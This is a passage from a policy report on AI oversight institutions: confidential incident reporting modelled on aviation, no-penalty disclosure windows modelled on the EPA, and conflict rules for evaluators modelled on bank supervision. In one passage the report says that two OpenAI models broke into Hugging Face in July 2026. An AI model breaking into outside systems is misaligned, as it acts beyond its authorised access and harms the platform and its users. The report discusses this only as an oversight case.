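An AI scheme should not copy this test. An engineer who skipped a check on a monitor to meet a deadline did so deliberately, so the aviation waiver would not cover them. Yet an overseer badly needs to hear about skipped checks, because other engineers on the team are probably skipping them too. A better test would exclude only people who knew they were breaking a safety rule or creating a serious danger.

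### The fight over the waiver in 1979

When NASA took over, one timely report still protected everyone involved in an incident. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the confidentiality. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver had blocked another 116. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

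Pilots, controllers and members of Congress objected. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. Under the compromise that followed, as Eisenbraun describes it, the waiver would protect only the person who filed the report. That person would have to prove they had filed it, and anyone with an earlier violation would be ineligible. In return, the ban on using reports for enforcement became a regulation.

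People kept reporting after the waiver was narrowed. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the figure at about 32,000. Some of that growth must have come from increased air traffic and wider knowledge of the programme. Still, the growth supports Reynard's view that a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties but not without a limit on how reports are used.

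An awkward precedent is the FAA's programme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the programme. But the FAA collected those reports itself, so once the immunity was gone, pilots had no independent custodian to rely on.

### How airlines, unions and the FAA decide cases together

Airlines began their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in the 1990s. An employee reports to the airline, and a committee decides what to do. The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2026) describes the usual committee as a manager, an FAA inspector and an employee representative, often from the employees' union.

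Suppose a mechanic reports fitting a part incorrectly because the instruction card listed two steps in the wrong order. The committee might accept the report, ask the mechanic to take a short refresher course and have the airline rewrite the card. The FAA would then take no enforcement action against the mechanic. NASA could have warned people about the card but could not have arranged the training, because it does not investigate individual cases and would soon have returned the mechanic's name.

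The committee works by consensus, which the FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002) defines as "the voluntary agreement of all representatives". If its members cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's representative decides how to handle the report. The union cannot veto an enforcement case, but the representative has to hear its argument first. If the committee rejects the report, the employee may face FAA enforcement, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Even then, the FAA generally has to rely on evidence other than the report, though it may use the report if the case appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

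The rules have become somewhat more favourable to employees. Under a 2018 law, reproduced in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, an employee's report is presumed to qualify for acceptance. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) gives committees discretion over late reports, which helps employees who did not realise at first that anything had gone wrong.

Because the employer sits on the committee, employees also need protection from the employer. In 2008 American Airlines' programme for pilots, one of the oldest, lapsed after the airline and the union failed to agree on how far the programme would shield pilots from discipline by the airline. The FAA's promise not to penalise pilots was not enough to keep the programme going.

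NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* identifies other weaknesses. Employees may hold back because of legal liability, and a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. What the company learns may also never reach its competitors, as happened with United's warning before the TWA crash. Many airlines now reduce this problem by sending copies of their reports to NASA.

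### Whether a plaintiff can demand the reports

After a crash, victims' families may want to know whether pilots had warned the airline about the same danger. Judges have disagreed about whether an airline must hand over such reports. In a case about a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for pilots' reports to American Airlines, because forced disclosure would discourage pilots from reporting. Because the privilege is qualified, a plaintiff with a strong enough need can overcome it.

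The judge in the Lexington case refused to recognise even that, because the law behind Part 193 limits what the FAA may disclose but gives airlines no privilege against plaintiffs. Both decisions came from trial courts, so neither binds other judges. An airline therefore cannot confidently tell a pilot that a report will stay out of court.

NASA's method depends less on whether a court upholds a claim of privilege. Plaintiffs can already read the de-identified reports in the public database, and once NASA has returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report, it has no name to disclose. An AI custodian should also delete the names of people who report.

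### What the reports have achieved

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts. Some safety fixes can be traced to these reports. In the 1970s NASA received two reports that controllers at Las Vegas had sent aircraft at 3,500 feet towards high ground. One of the pilots had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In 2023 Los Angeles International Airport agreed, after an alert, to enlarge and move a painted X marking pavement closed to aircraft. NASA also says its reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight.

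NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything, so its alerts work only if someone else acts. Billings and colleagues followed up on the first 130 alerts and received 108 responses. In 70 of these cases, the FAA or another body had acted, was acting or planned to act. But in 19 of the 70, the work had begun before the alert arrived, so the alerts may have prompted action in about half of the 108 cases.

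Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. Reynard thinks it is reasonable to believe the system has saved lives, but concedes that it is "impossible to document a non-event". NASA's analysts may check a report only with its author. A single report is therefore only a reason to investigate, and the investigation has to happen outside the reporting system.

The number of reports is an even worse guide to safety, because people choose whether to report. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The share from air traffic controllers has fallen from about a third in 1976 to 3% in February 2026, but controllers now have a separate programme with its own protections. Even the people who run a programme can be unsure why the number changed. Reports to a programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to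 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested seasonal effects and safer flying as reasons, but also that fewer people might be taking part.

An overseer should expect the same problem with AI. If one developer's staff file 40 reports in a year and another's file none, the second company may have better monitoring, or its engineers may be more afraid to report. Ranking developers by their number of reports would also give managers a reason to discourage reporting.

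### What an AI scheme would have to change

AI engineers do not need a licence to work, so a promise not to suspend one would be worthless to them. They are more likely to fear being dismissed, losing company shares, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This helps an engineer who wants to accuse the company of something serious, but it does much less for one who wants to admit a harmless mistake, such as setting an alert threshold too high for three weeks. Aviation gets much of its most useful information from such admissions.

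The overseer should therefore require the developer to promise its staff four things:

- It will not discipline or dismiss anyone for reporting, or use the report as evidence against them. This would not protect people who deliberately create a serious danger.
- Its confidentiality agreements will not apply to reports made to the custodian.
- If it dismisses a reporter within a year and knew about the report, it must show that it had an independent reason.
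- Staff can enforce these promises themselves, even though only the developer and the overseer sign the agreement.

A research body with no regulatory, purchasing or commercial ties to developers would be a better custodian than CAISI or an evaluator such as METR. CAISI cannot fine developers today, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, where all three bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator. METR cannot punish anyone, but it depends on the developer for access. The research body would not have to specialise in AI at the outset, as long as it hired people who did. NASA, for example, already handles confidential reports about railway safety in partnership with the Federal Railroad Administration.

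De-identification would also be harder. Thousands of pilots might have misheard a clearance at a busy airport, but perhaps only five people at a developer maintain a particular monitor. Deleting the reporter's name would not stop a manager from guessing who had reported a fault in it. The custodian should describe the fault in general terms and let the reporter read any alert before it goes out. If the danger can wait, the custodian should also hold the alert until similar reports arrive from other companies.

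The developer needs separate protection because its main fear is a fine. If the overseer could use an engineer's report to fine the developer, managers would have a strong reason to stop engineers from reporting. The FAA avoids this problem through 14 CFR 91.25, which bars it from using reports in "any enforcement action", including one against the reporter's employer, but lets it act on evidence from elsewhere. An AI scheme should copy that ban, but an engineer's report should not excuse the developer from penalties for faults the overseer discovers independently. The FAA's 2026 notice also separates the two kinds of protection. Its new corporate version of the action programme is for "individuals in the company, not for the company itself", and an airline that wants relief for its own violations must disclose them through a separate programme.

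## Setting a no-penalty window for companies

When a developer discovers it has broken a rule, it can report the violation or stay silent and hope nobody finds out. A no-penalty window is meant to make reporting the better choice for the developer. Only a body that can punish developers, such as California's attorney general or the European Commission, can offer one.

### When reporting is cheaper than silence

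*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard analysis. Suppose a violation carries a $50 million penalty and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it. Staying silent then costs the developer $10 million on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less than that.

Reporting may also lead to leaks and lawsuits. If these add $4 million to the developer's expected losses, the penalty for a reported violation has to be under $6 million. A 75% discount would leave a penalty of $12.5 million, so the developer would stay silent. If leaks and lawsuits add more than $10 million, even a complete waiver is not enough. The regulator then has to reduce those losses through its promises about confidentiality and how it will use the information, or raise the expected penalty for staying silent.

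A developer generally reports if r + c < p × s, where r is the reduced penalty, c is the other cost of reporting, p is the chance of detection, and s is the full penalty.

Kaplow and Shavell show that reducing the penalty for companies that report themselves need not encourage violations. A company deciding whether to break a rule compares what it would gain with what it expects to pay. Without a window, it expects to pay $10 million. If the reduced penalty and the other costs of reporting also come to almost $10 million, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and an early report may let it limit the harm.

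A complete waiver upsets this balance. The developer in the example would lose only the $4 million from leaks and lawsuits, so it might skip a safety test that costs $7 million and then report itself. A regulator that waives the whole penalty therefore needs another way to make the violation unprofitable.

The basic analysis assumes that a company knows whether it has broken the rule, cares only about average costs, and pays nothing for reporting beyond the reduced penalty. It also assumes that inspections always reveal the truth. Kaplow and Shavell relax some of these assumptions. A company that dislikes risk is easier to persuade to report, because it would rather pay a certain sum than gamble on a $50 million fine. Inspectors' mistakes make companies harder to persuade. If inspectors overlook a quarter of the violations they examine, staying silent costs a company only $7.5 million on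 average. Reports also cost money to process, and for minor violations that cost may exceed the savings.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why companies stay silent: the discount may be too small, the company may underestimate its risk or not realise that it broke a rule, or it may know that its violation is unusually hard to detect. The last is a particular worry with AI because a developer knows much better than any regulator which of its internal systems leave a record.

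SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a developer with a 20% chance of being caught faces an expected fine of up to $200,000 if it stays silent. It could easily spend more than that on lawyers after reporting. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% is €1.2 billion, so even a 5% chance of the maximum fine is an expected fine of €60 million. The EU can therefore offer developers much more than SB 53 can by waiving fines for those that come forward.

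### How the EPA decides who qualifies

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a no-penalty window, its Audit Policy, since 1995. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) contains the revised terms, and a summary from EPA (2021) describes the same main incentive.

The EPA divides a civil penalty into the profit the company made by not complying and an added punishment. A company that meets nine conditions avoids the whole punishment. If it meets all of them except having found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, the EPA cuts the punishment by 75%. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, although the Justice Department makes the final decision and guilty individuals can still face charges.

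Suppose a factory saved $2 million by not installing a required filter, and the punishment is $8 million on top of repaying that saving. If the EPA finds the violation, the factory pays $10 million. If an employee notices it by chance and the factory reports it, the factory pays $4 million. If the factory's audit programme finds it instead, the factory pays only the $2 million it saved, because the EPA also rewards companies for looking for violations.

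Five design choices do most of the work:

- Discovery. The company must find the violation through voluntary checks, not monitoring that the law already requires. It must also find it before the government or a third party probably would have. A violation found voluntarily can still qualify if the law then obliges the company to report it.
- Deadline. The company has 21 days to disclose in writing, or less if another law sets a shorter limit. The period starts when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that there may be a violation. A manager therefore cannot gain time by keeping the news from the company's lawyers.
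- Repair. The company normally has 60 days to correct the violation. It must also remedy any harm and take steps to prevent a recurrence.
- Repeat violations. A facility gets no relief if the same or a closely related violation occurred there in the past three years. For a company with several facilities, a pattern of such violations within five years also rules out relief.
- Profit. The EPA may still collect what the company gained, unless the amount is insignificant. Otherwise a company could undercut its law-abiding competitors by complying late.

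The rule on independent discovery fits Kaplow and Shavell's analysis. They argue that the penalty reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they are close to catching the person.

Taking back the profit protects deterrence, but it also makes reporting more expensive. In the $50 million example, suppose $7 million of the penalty is profit. Even if the regulator waives the other $43 million, reporting costs $11 million, including leaks and lawsuits, while silence costs $10 million. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 22% to make reporting cheaper than silence. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, list the EPA's treatment of profit among the policy's perceived shortcomings, along with uncertainty about prosecution and the EPA's freedom to decide what a company must do to prevent a recurrence.

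Some states went further and passed laws that keep audits secret or give companies immunity. The EPA opposes both. It argues that secrecy hides evidence from investigators and people harmed by pollution, and that immunity prevents penalties that match the seriousness of a violation.

### What companies disclosed, and when

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In an EPA survey of users, 88% said they would use the policy again. That is weak evidence of success, since companies would probably like a policy that reduced their penalties.

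Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the disclosed violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. In *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, Stretesky (2006) likewise found that companies tended to use the policy more for breaches of reporting rules, such as missing paperwork, than for serious emissions or permit violations. Large companies also used it more than small ones.

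Researchers disagree about whether enforcement encourages disclosure. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Stretesky compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that did not, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose.

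The choice of comparison group may explain some of this disagreement. The 551 companies in Stretesky's comparison group had all been caught breaking an environmental law, so regulators had probably watched them more closely than ordinary companies. That would make an effect of enforcement harder to see. Short and Toffel's result is also consistent with the arithmetic, since a recent inspection makes the next one feel more likely. On balance, a regulator should assume that companies will report few serious violations during its no-penalty window unless they expect to be caught anyway.

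*Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers some evidence on what happens after disclosure. It reports Short's finding that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better, but only under certain conditions.

### How Southwest kept flying uninspected planes

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program had sensible conditions too. An airline that disclosed a violation got an administrative response, such as a letter of correction, instead of a fine. The violation could not appear intentional or suggest that the airline was unqualified. The airline had to stop it immediately, report it before the FAA learned of it another way, and propose a comprehensive fix with a schedule and a follow-up audit. *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA’s Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), the Transportation Department inspector general's testimony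 to Congress, describes how the programme failed at Southwest Airlines.

An FAA directive required airlines to inspect older Boeing 737s for cracks in the fuselage every 4,500 flights. The danger was well known. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 had lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, killing one person.

On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed some of these inspections. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline that 100 planes might be affected. FAA rules required Southwest to ground any plane that had missed its inspection, and the inspector to make sure that it did. Instead, he encouraged the airline to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty.

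Southwest filed the disclosure on March 19 and said it had stopped violating the directive. But the planes were still flying, and the inspector knew it. Southwest officials later said he had given them verbal permission. On March 22 another FAA inspector, at Chicago's Midway airport, saw a mechanic repairing a crack in one of the planes, which had flown the day before. The next day Southwest reported that it had finished the inspections. It had found cracks in five planes.

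By the final count, 46 planes had made 61,224 flights in violation of the directive over up to nine months. The inspector general estimated that these flights carried six million passengers. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) found that 1,451 of the flights, with about 145,000 passengers, took place in the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA about the violations.

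Southwest proposed to fix the problem by counseling its staff on reviewing directives properly and adding one employee to the group responsible. The inspector accepted this and closed the case a few weeks later, without needing a manager's approval. The FAA did not obtain the planes' tail numbers until November, so for eight months it could not check whether Southwest had inspected every plane.

Between December 2006 and March 2008, Southwest violated four directives a total of eight times and disclosed each violation. The FAA accepted five of these disclosures into the programme.

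An internal FAA review had concluded by April 2007 that the inspector was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. In March 2008 it proposed a $10.2 million fine, which would have been the largest ever against an airline. *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports Southwest's reply that the inspections were "routine and redundant" and had never been a safety issue. The airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

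The written conditions would have prevented most of this if anyone had enforced them. Southwest had not stopped the violation, and its fix did not address the weakness in how it tracked inspections. But one official could accept the disclosure, waive the penalty and close the case, and refusing would have exposed his own failure to ground the planes.

Staying silent would also have cost Southwest little. The FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with directives since 1999, and 21 key inspections were at least five years overdue. Because neither silence nor disclosure was expensive, the airline had little financial reason to fix the underlying system.

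The inspector general still supported voluntary disclosure in principle. He recommended that a supervisor review each disclosure before the FAA accepts it and again before the FAA closes it. He also recommended that inspectors verify that the airline has corrected the cause, and that they check whether an earlier fix worked before accepting a second report of the same problem. The FAA agreed to these changes.

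### Why the EU's lenient year did little for disclosure

The EU has tried a different kind of leniency with AI developers. From August 2, 2025, companies that released new general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties for another year. The Commission also promised leeway to companies that signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. If they didn't implement every commitment immediately, its AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith. The Commission wrote that the office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act".

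Another European Commission page has a weaker version, in which the AI Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments". A developer's lawyer would worry about the word "necessarily". The Commission did not promise in either version to keep what it learned during the year out of later enforcement.

By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The promise of leniency was probably a small part of the code's appeal, because nobody faced a fine that year. Signing also made it easier to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission had warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information and model access.

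The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the Commission, explains that the AI Office can now request information and access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The office still prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

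The risk developers now take by staying silent depends on how likely they are to be caught. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team for examining every frontier developer. But the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's models, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). An engineer who knows about a hidden fault may increase the chance of detection more than several extra inspectors would.

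The lenient year was a grace period, which differs from standing relief for companies that report promptly:

| | Grace period | Standing relief |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Every company covered by the new rule, or every company that signs up | A company that reports a particular violation |
| What the company must do | Work towards compliance | Report on time, stop the violation and repair the cause |
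| When it ends | On a fixed date | It stays open, but each violation has its own deadline |
| What it is good for | New rules that companies are still learning to follow | Faults that will keep occurring |

A grace period can discourage disclosure. If a developer faces no penalty whether or not it reports a fault, it loses nothing by staying silent, but reporting still costs it the $4 million from leaks and lawsuits. A regulator that wants to learn about faults should therefore make leniency depend on reporting them.

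An incident near the end of the EU's lenient year supports this. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He may not have known everything OpenAI told the AI Office in private, but a year of good relations should have produced early notice.

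The EU still has no standing relief from fines for these developers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but the article provides no discount for self-reporting. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, does include self-reporting as a factor. The Commission could fill this gap by publishing a policy, as it already has for price-fixing cartels, where the first company to confess can escape its fine entirely.

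### Protecting the people who look for faults

Brundage and colleagues propose a different protection, called a safe harbour, for auditors and outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. An auditor might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue for far more than the auditor was paid. Researchers also worry that a developer will suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of service.

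The protection would cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, but only for researchers who tested under published rules, disclosed their findings responsibly, and did not misuse sensitive information or break other laws. If someone disputed whether researchers had met these conditions, the researchers would have to show that they had. Developers could promise most of this by contract without waiting for legislation.

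Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about protecting developers. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit. They also want to avoid leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. A no-penalty window is narrower than the protection they criticise, because victims can still sue and the developer must reveal and repair a specific fault.

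The two protections can support each other. If safer conditions for researchers raised the chance of detection from 20% to 30%, the expected cost of silence for the developer in the example would rise from $10 million to $15 million. The regulator could then charge up to $11 million for a reported violation, almost twice as much as before, and still expect the developer to report.

### Terms for an AI window

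A regulator could adapt the EPA's policy as follows. Some violations should never qualify, and those belong among the agreement's exceptions.

1. Count faults found through required monitoring. The EPA excludes them, but AI laws and codes increasingly require developers to monitor their models, so the same exclusion could rule out most of what they find.
2. Don't penalise a developer for giving evaluators access. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs would probably find many faults eventually. If that disqualified the developer, it would have a reason to restrict the evaluator. A developer should get full relief if it reports before the evaluator raises the fault, and partial relief if it reports within a week afterwards.
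3. Set two deadlines. The developer should send a short notice within three days and a full report within 21, or sooner where the law requires it. The period should start when an employee has good reason to suspect a violation, and no later than seven days after an automated alert. Otherwise a developer could gain time by leaving alerts unread.
4. Require the developer to stop first. It should contain the fault before it gets any relief, for example by switching off the internal agent involved. If it falsely states that it has done so, as Southwest did, it should lose the relief.
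5. Have a second official approve the relief and close the case. Someone outside the team that deals with the developer should also test the repair, and the regulator should know from the start which models and systems are affected.
6. Reduce relief for repeat violations instead of ending it. A developer that faces the full $50 million for a second disclosure will hide the fault. The regulator could inspect it more closely instead. If that raised the chance of detection to 60%, silence would cost $30 million, and the regulator could charge up to $26 million for a reported repeat. It should judge whether a fault is a repeat by its cause, since developers replace their models too often for a rule based on the model to work.
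7. Take back the money saved, and the time. A developer that skips a safety test saves salaries and computing power, but its main gain may be an earlier release. That gain is hard to price, so the regulator should require the developer to suspend the model's use until it has completed the test.

California's attorney general could probably adopt terms like these without new legislation. The EPA's policy is only guidance for settling cases. A later attorney general could withdraw California's policy, so its terms should include a promise that any change will apply only to disclosures made afterward.

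A waiver from one regulator does not bind the others. A developer that reports a violation to California may increase its risk of a fine from the EU, and its lawyers will weigh that risk when advising whether to report. The EPA reduces a similar problem by generally deferring to a state's decision to lower a penalty, as long as the state's policy meets minimum federal standards. AI regulators could agree to defer to one another in the same way when a developer reports to all of them within the same deadline.

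## Setting rules for the overseer's own staff

Promises about confidentiality and how information will be used depend on the overseer's staff, who read the developer's files and may later work for one of its rivals. Staff may also become too friendly with the people they examine to criticise them. Bank supervisors have rules against both dangers because they have stationed examiners inside large banks for decades.

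### How resident examiners work

At each of the largest national banks, an OCC examiner-in-charge leads a resident team. The team reads the bank's internal risk and audit reports, meets its managers, and checks whether it has fixed earlier problems. Specialists join to examine areas such as trading models or anti-money-laundering controls. If the team finds a weakness, it tells the bank in writing what to correct and follows up until the bank has corrected it. The bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them.

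After a year or two, a resident examiner knows which reports the managers rely on and who will answer a question frankly. But the same closeness can make examiners deferential. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that examiners hesitated to challenge the banks or their own superiors. One person he interviewed recalled, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it regulates.

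### Whom the bank rules protect

The criminal law on leaks by bank examiners is narrow. Under 18 U.S.C. 1906, an examiner who reveals, without permission or a court order, the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans faces up to a year in prison. The section does not cover other leaks, including an examiner's opinion of the bank's managers. For those, prosecutors need a different law, such as the Trade Secrets Act or the law against stealing government property.

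Two other sections, 18 U.S.C. 212 and 213, make it a crime for a bank to give its examiner a loan or gift and for the examiner to accept one. Congress relaxed the ban in 2003 to let examiners get a credit card or a mortgage on their main home from the bank, on the same terms as other customers. Ethics rules forbid OCC employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning bank shares. The OCC and the Federal Reserve generally move the lead examiners of the largest banks to new assignments after about five years.

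The rule on later employment followed a scandal at Riggs Bank. A Senate investigation reported in 2004 that the OCC's lead examiner there had advised against formal action over the bank's weak money-laundering controls and had then taken a job at Riggs. Congress responded that year with 12 U.S.C. 1820(k). It applies to anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner, with continuing and broad responsibility for that bank, for at least two of their last 12 months in government. They may not accept pay from the bank or its parent company for a year after leaving. Violators face a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from banking of up to five years, or both.

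The statute protects the public from an examiner who goes easy on a future employer, but it does not stop a senior examiner from examining one bank on Friday and joining its main competitor on Monday. A bank worried about what a rival might learn has to rely on the secrecy rules.

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of disclosure (section 1906) | The bank and its borrowers | Most of what examiners write about the bank |
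| Ban on loans and gifts | The public, and banks that an examiner might pressure for favours | Friendship, and hopes of a job |
| Ban on holdings | The public, and banks whose rivals an examiner might own shares in | Shares held by friends and adult relatives |
| Rotation | The public | The new examiner has to learn the bank from the beginning |
| One-year employment bar | The public | Jobs at rival banks, and less senior examiners |

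### The Goldman Sachs leak

Rohit Bansal worked at the New York Fed for about seven years, and his last job there was supervising a small New York bank. In July 2014 he joined the Goldman Sachs group that advised financial companies. The one-year bar kept him from working for the bank he had supervised, but he had never been Goldman's senior examiner, so he could start there immediately. According to New York State's financial regulator, Goldman knew about the restriction and still let him work on its advice to that bank.

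Bansal then obtained about 35 confidential documents, on about 20 occasions, from Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed. Bansal was caught that autumn after he shared confidential material with people at Goldman and one of them raised the alarm. Goldman reported the leak to regulators and fired Bansal and his supervisor, and the New York Fed fired Gross.

Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, theft of government property. Bansal received two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and Gross received one year, 200 hours and $2,000. The Federal Reserve also barred Bansal from banking. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State in 2015 and agreed not to take on certain consulting work there for three years. In 2016 it paid another $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve, which had found that Goldman's staff had been using confidential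 supervisory information in presentations to clients since at least 2012.

The fines on Goldman gave every other bank a reason to ask recruits from supervisors what confidential information they had brought. An AI overseer can't fine a developer that receives a leak unless a statute lets it, and the leaker's contract does not bind the recipient. The developer whose secrets leaked could sue the recipient under trade secrets law, but a damaging incident report may not count as a trade secret. An evaluator should therefore require every developer it works with to promise not to seek or use another developer's confidential information when hiring the evaluator's former staff.

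The leak also depended on someone who still worked at the Reserve Bank. In 2016 the Federal Reserve told Reserve Bank employees not to discuss official business with former officers for a year after they left, and it applied the one-year employment bar to more examiners. An AI evaluator needs a similar rule for conversations with former colleagues, especially because social ties to AI companies are strong in this field, as METR has acknowledged of its own staff.

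### Does the revolving door weaken supervision?

Examiners might be lenient with the companies they regulate to win a job there, which economists call the quid pro quo hypothesis. They might instead be strict, because strict and complicated work shows employers how well they know the rules. Economists call this the regulatory schooling hypothesis.

Most of the evidence from banking favours the schooling explanation. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced careers through a large collection of public CVs. When regulators in a state took more enforcement actions, more people moved into regulation and more regulators left for private jobs. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, regulators should have been less attractive to them during strict periods. The study also found that regulatory agencies were struggling to keep staff, particularly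 the better educated.

Agarwal and the same three economists reached a compatible result in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how each treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often, but the researchers found no sign that state supervisors were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial companies became less risky after hiring former regulators, which suggests that the companies hired them for their skill in managing risk.

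Research on individual decisions is less reassuring. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private practice generally got tougher results, but there were signs of leniency among those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the commission.

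AI evaluation probably resembles the patent office more than it resembles banking. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of banks, so an evaluator can often guess who their next employer might be. Developers also pay far more than nonprofits. But few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them learned at a developer. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or possible future at one would leave the overseer short of skilled staff. It makes more sense to focus on the times when temptation is greatest, such as when an evaluator is discussing a job with the company they are evaluating.

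### Conflicts that a checklist can miss

Evaluators have begun to use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's common standard for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while evaluating the developer. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

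One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment, as Bak-Coleman points out. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, but readers can't tell from a disclosure whether the evaluator softened a judgement. The rule for US officials is stricter. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, an official who is negotiating for a job with a company commits a crime by taking part in a government matter that affects the company's finances. CAISI's staff have to step aside in that situation, and METR's should too.

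Organisations, like individuals, can have conflicts of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the assessment. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still do honest work, but each developer has reason to worry about the other's ties to it. For medical guidelines, two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator partly owned by a developer's rival could help with the technical work while someone else writes the conclusions.

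Money can also influence an evaluator whose staff own no shares. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace but does not pay Transluce. These ties are much weaker than a fee, but an evaluator that needs a developer's models for its research could lose access to them over a harsh report.

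### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

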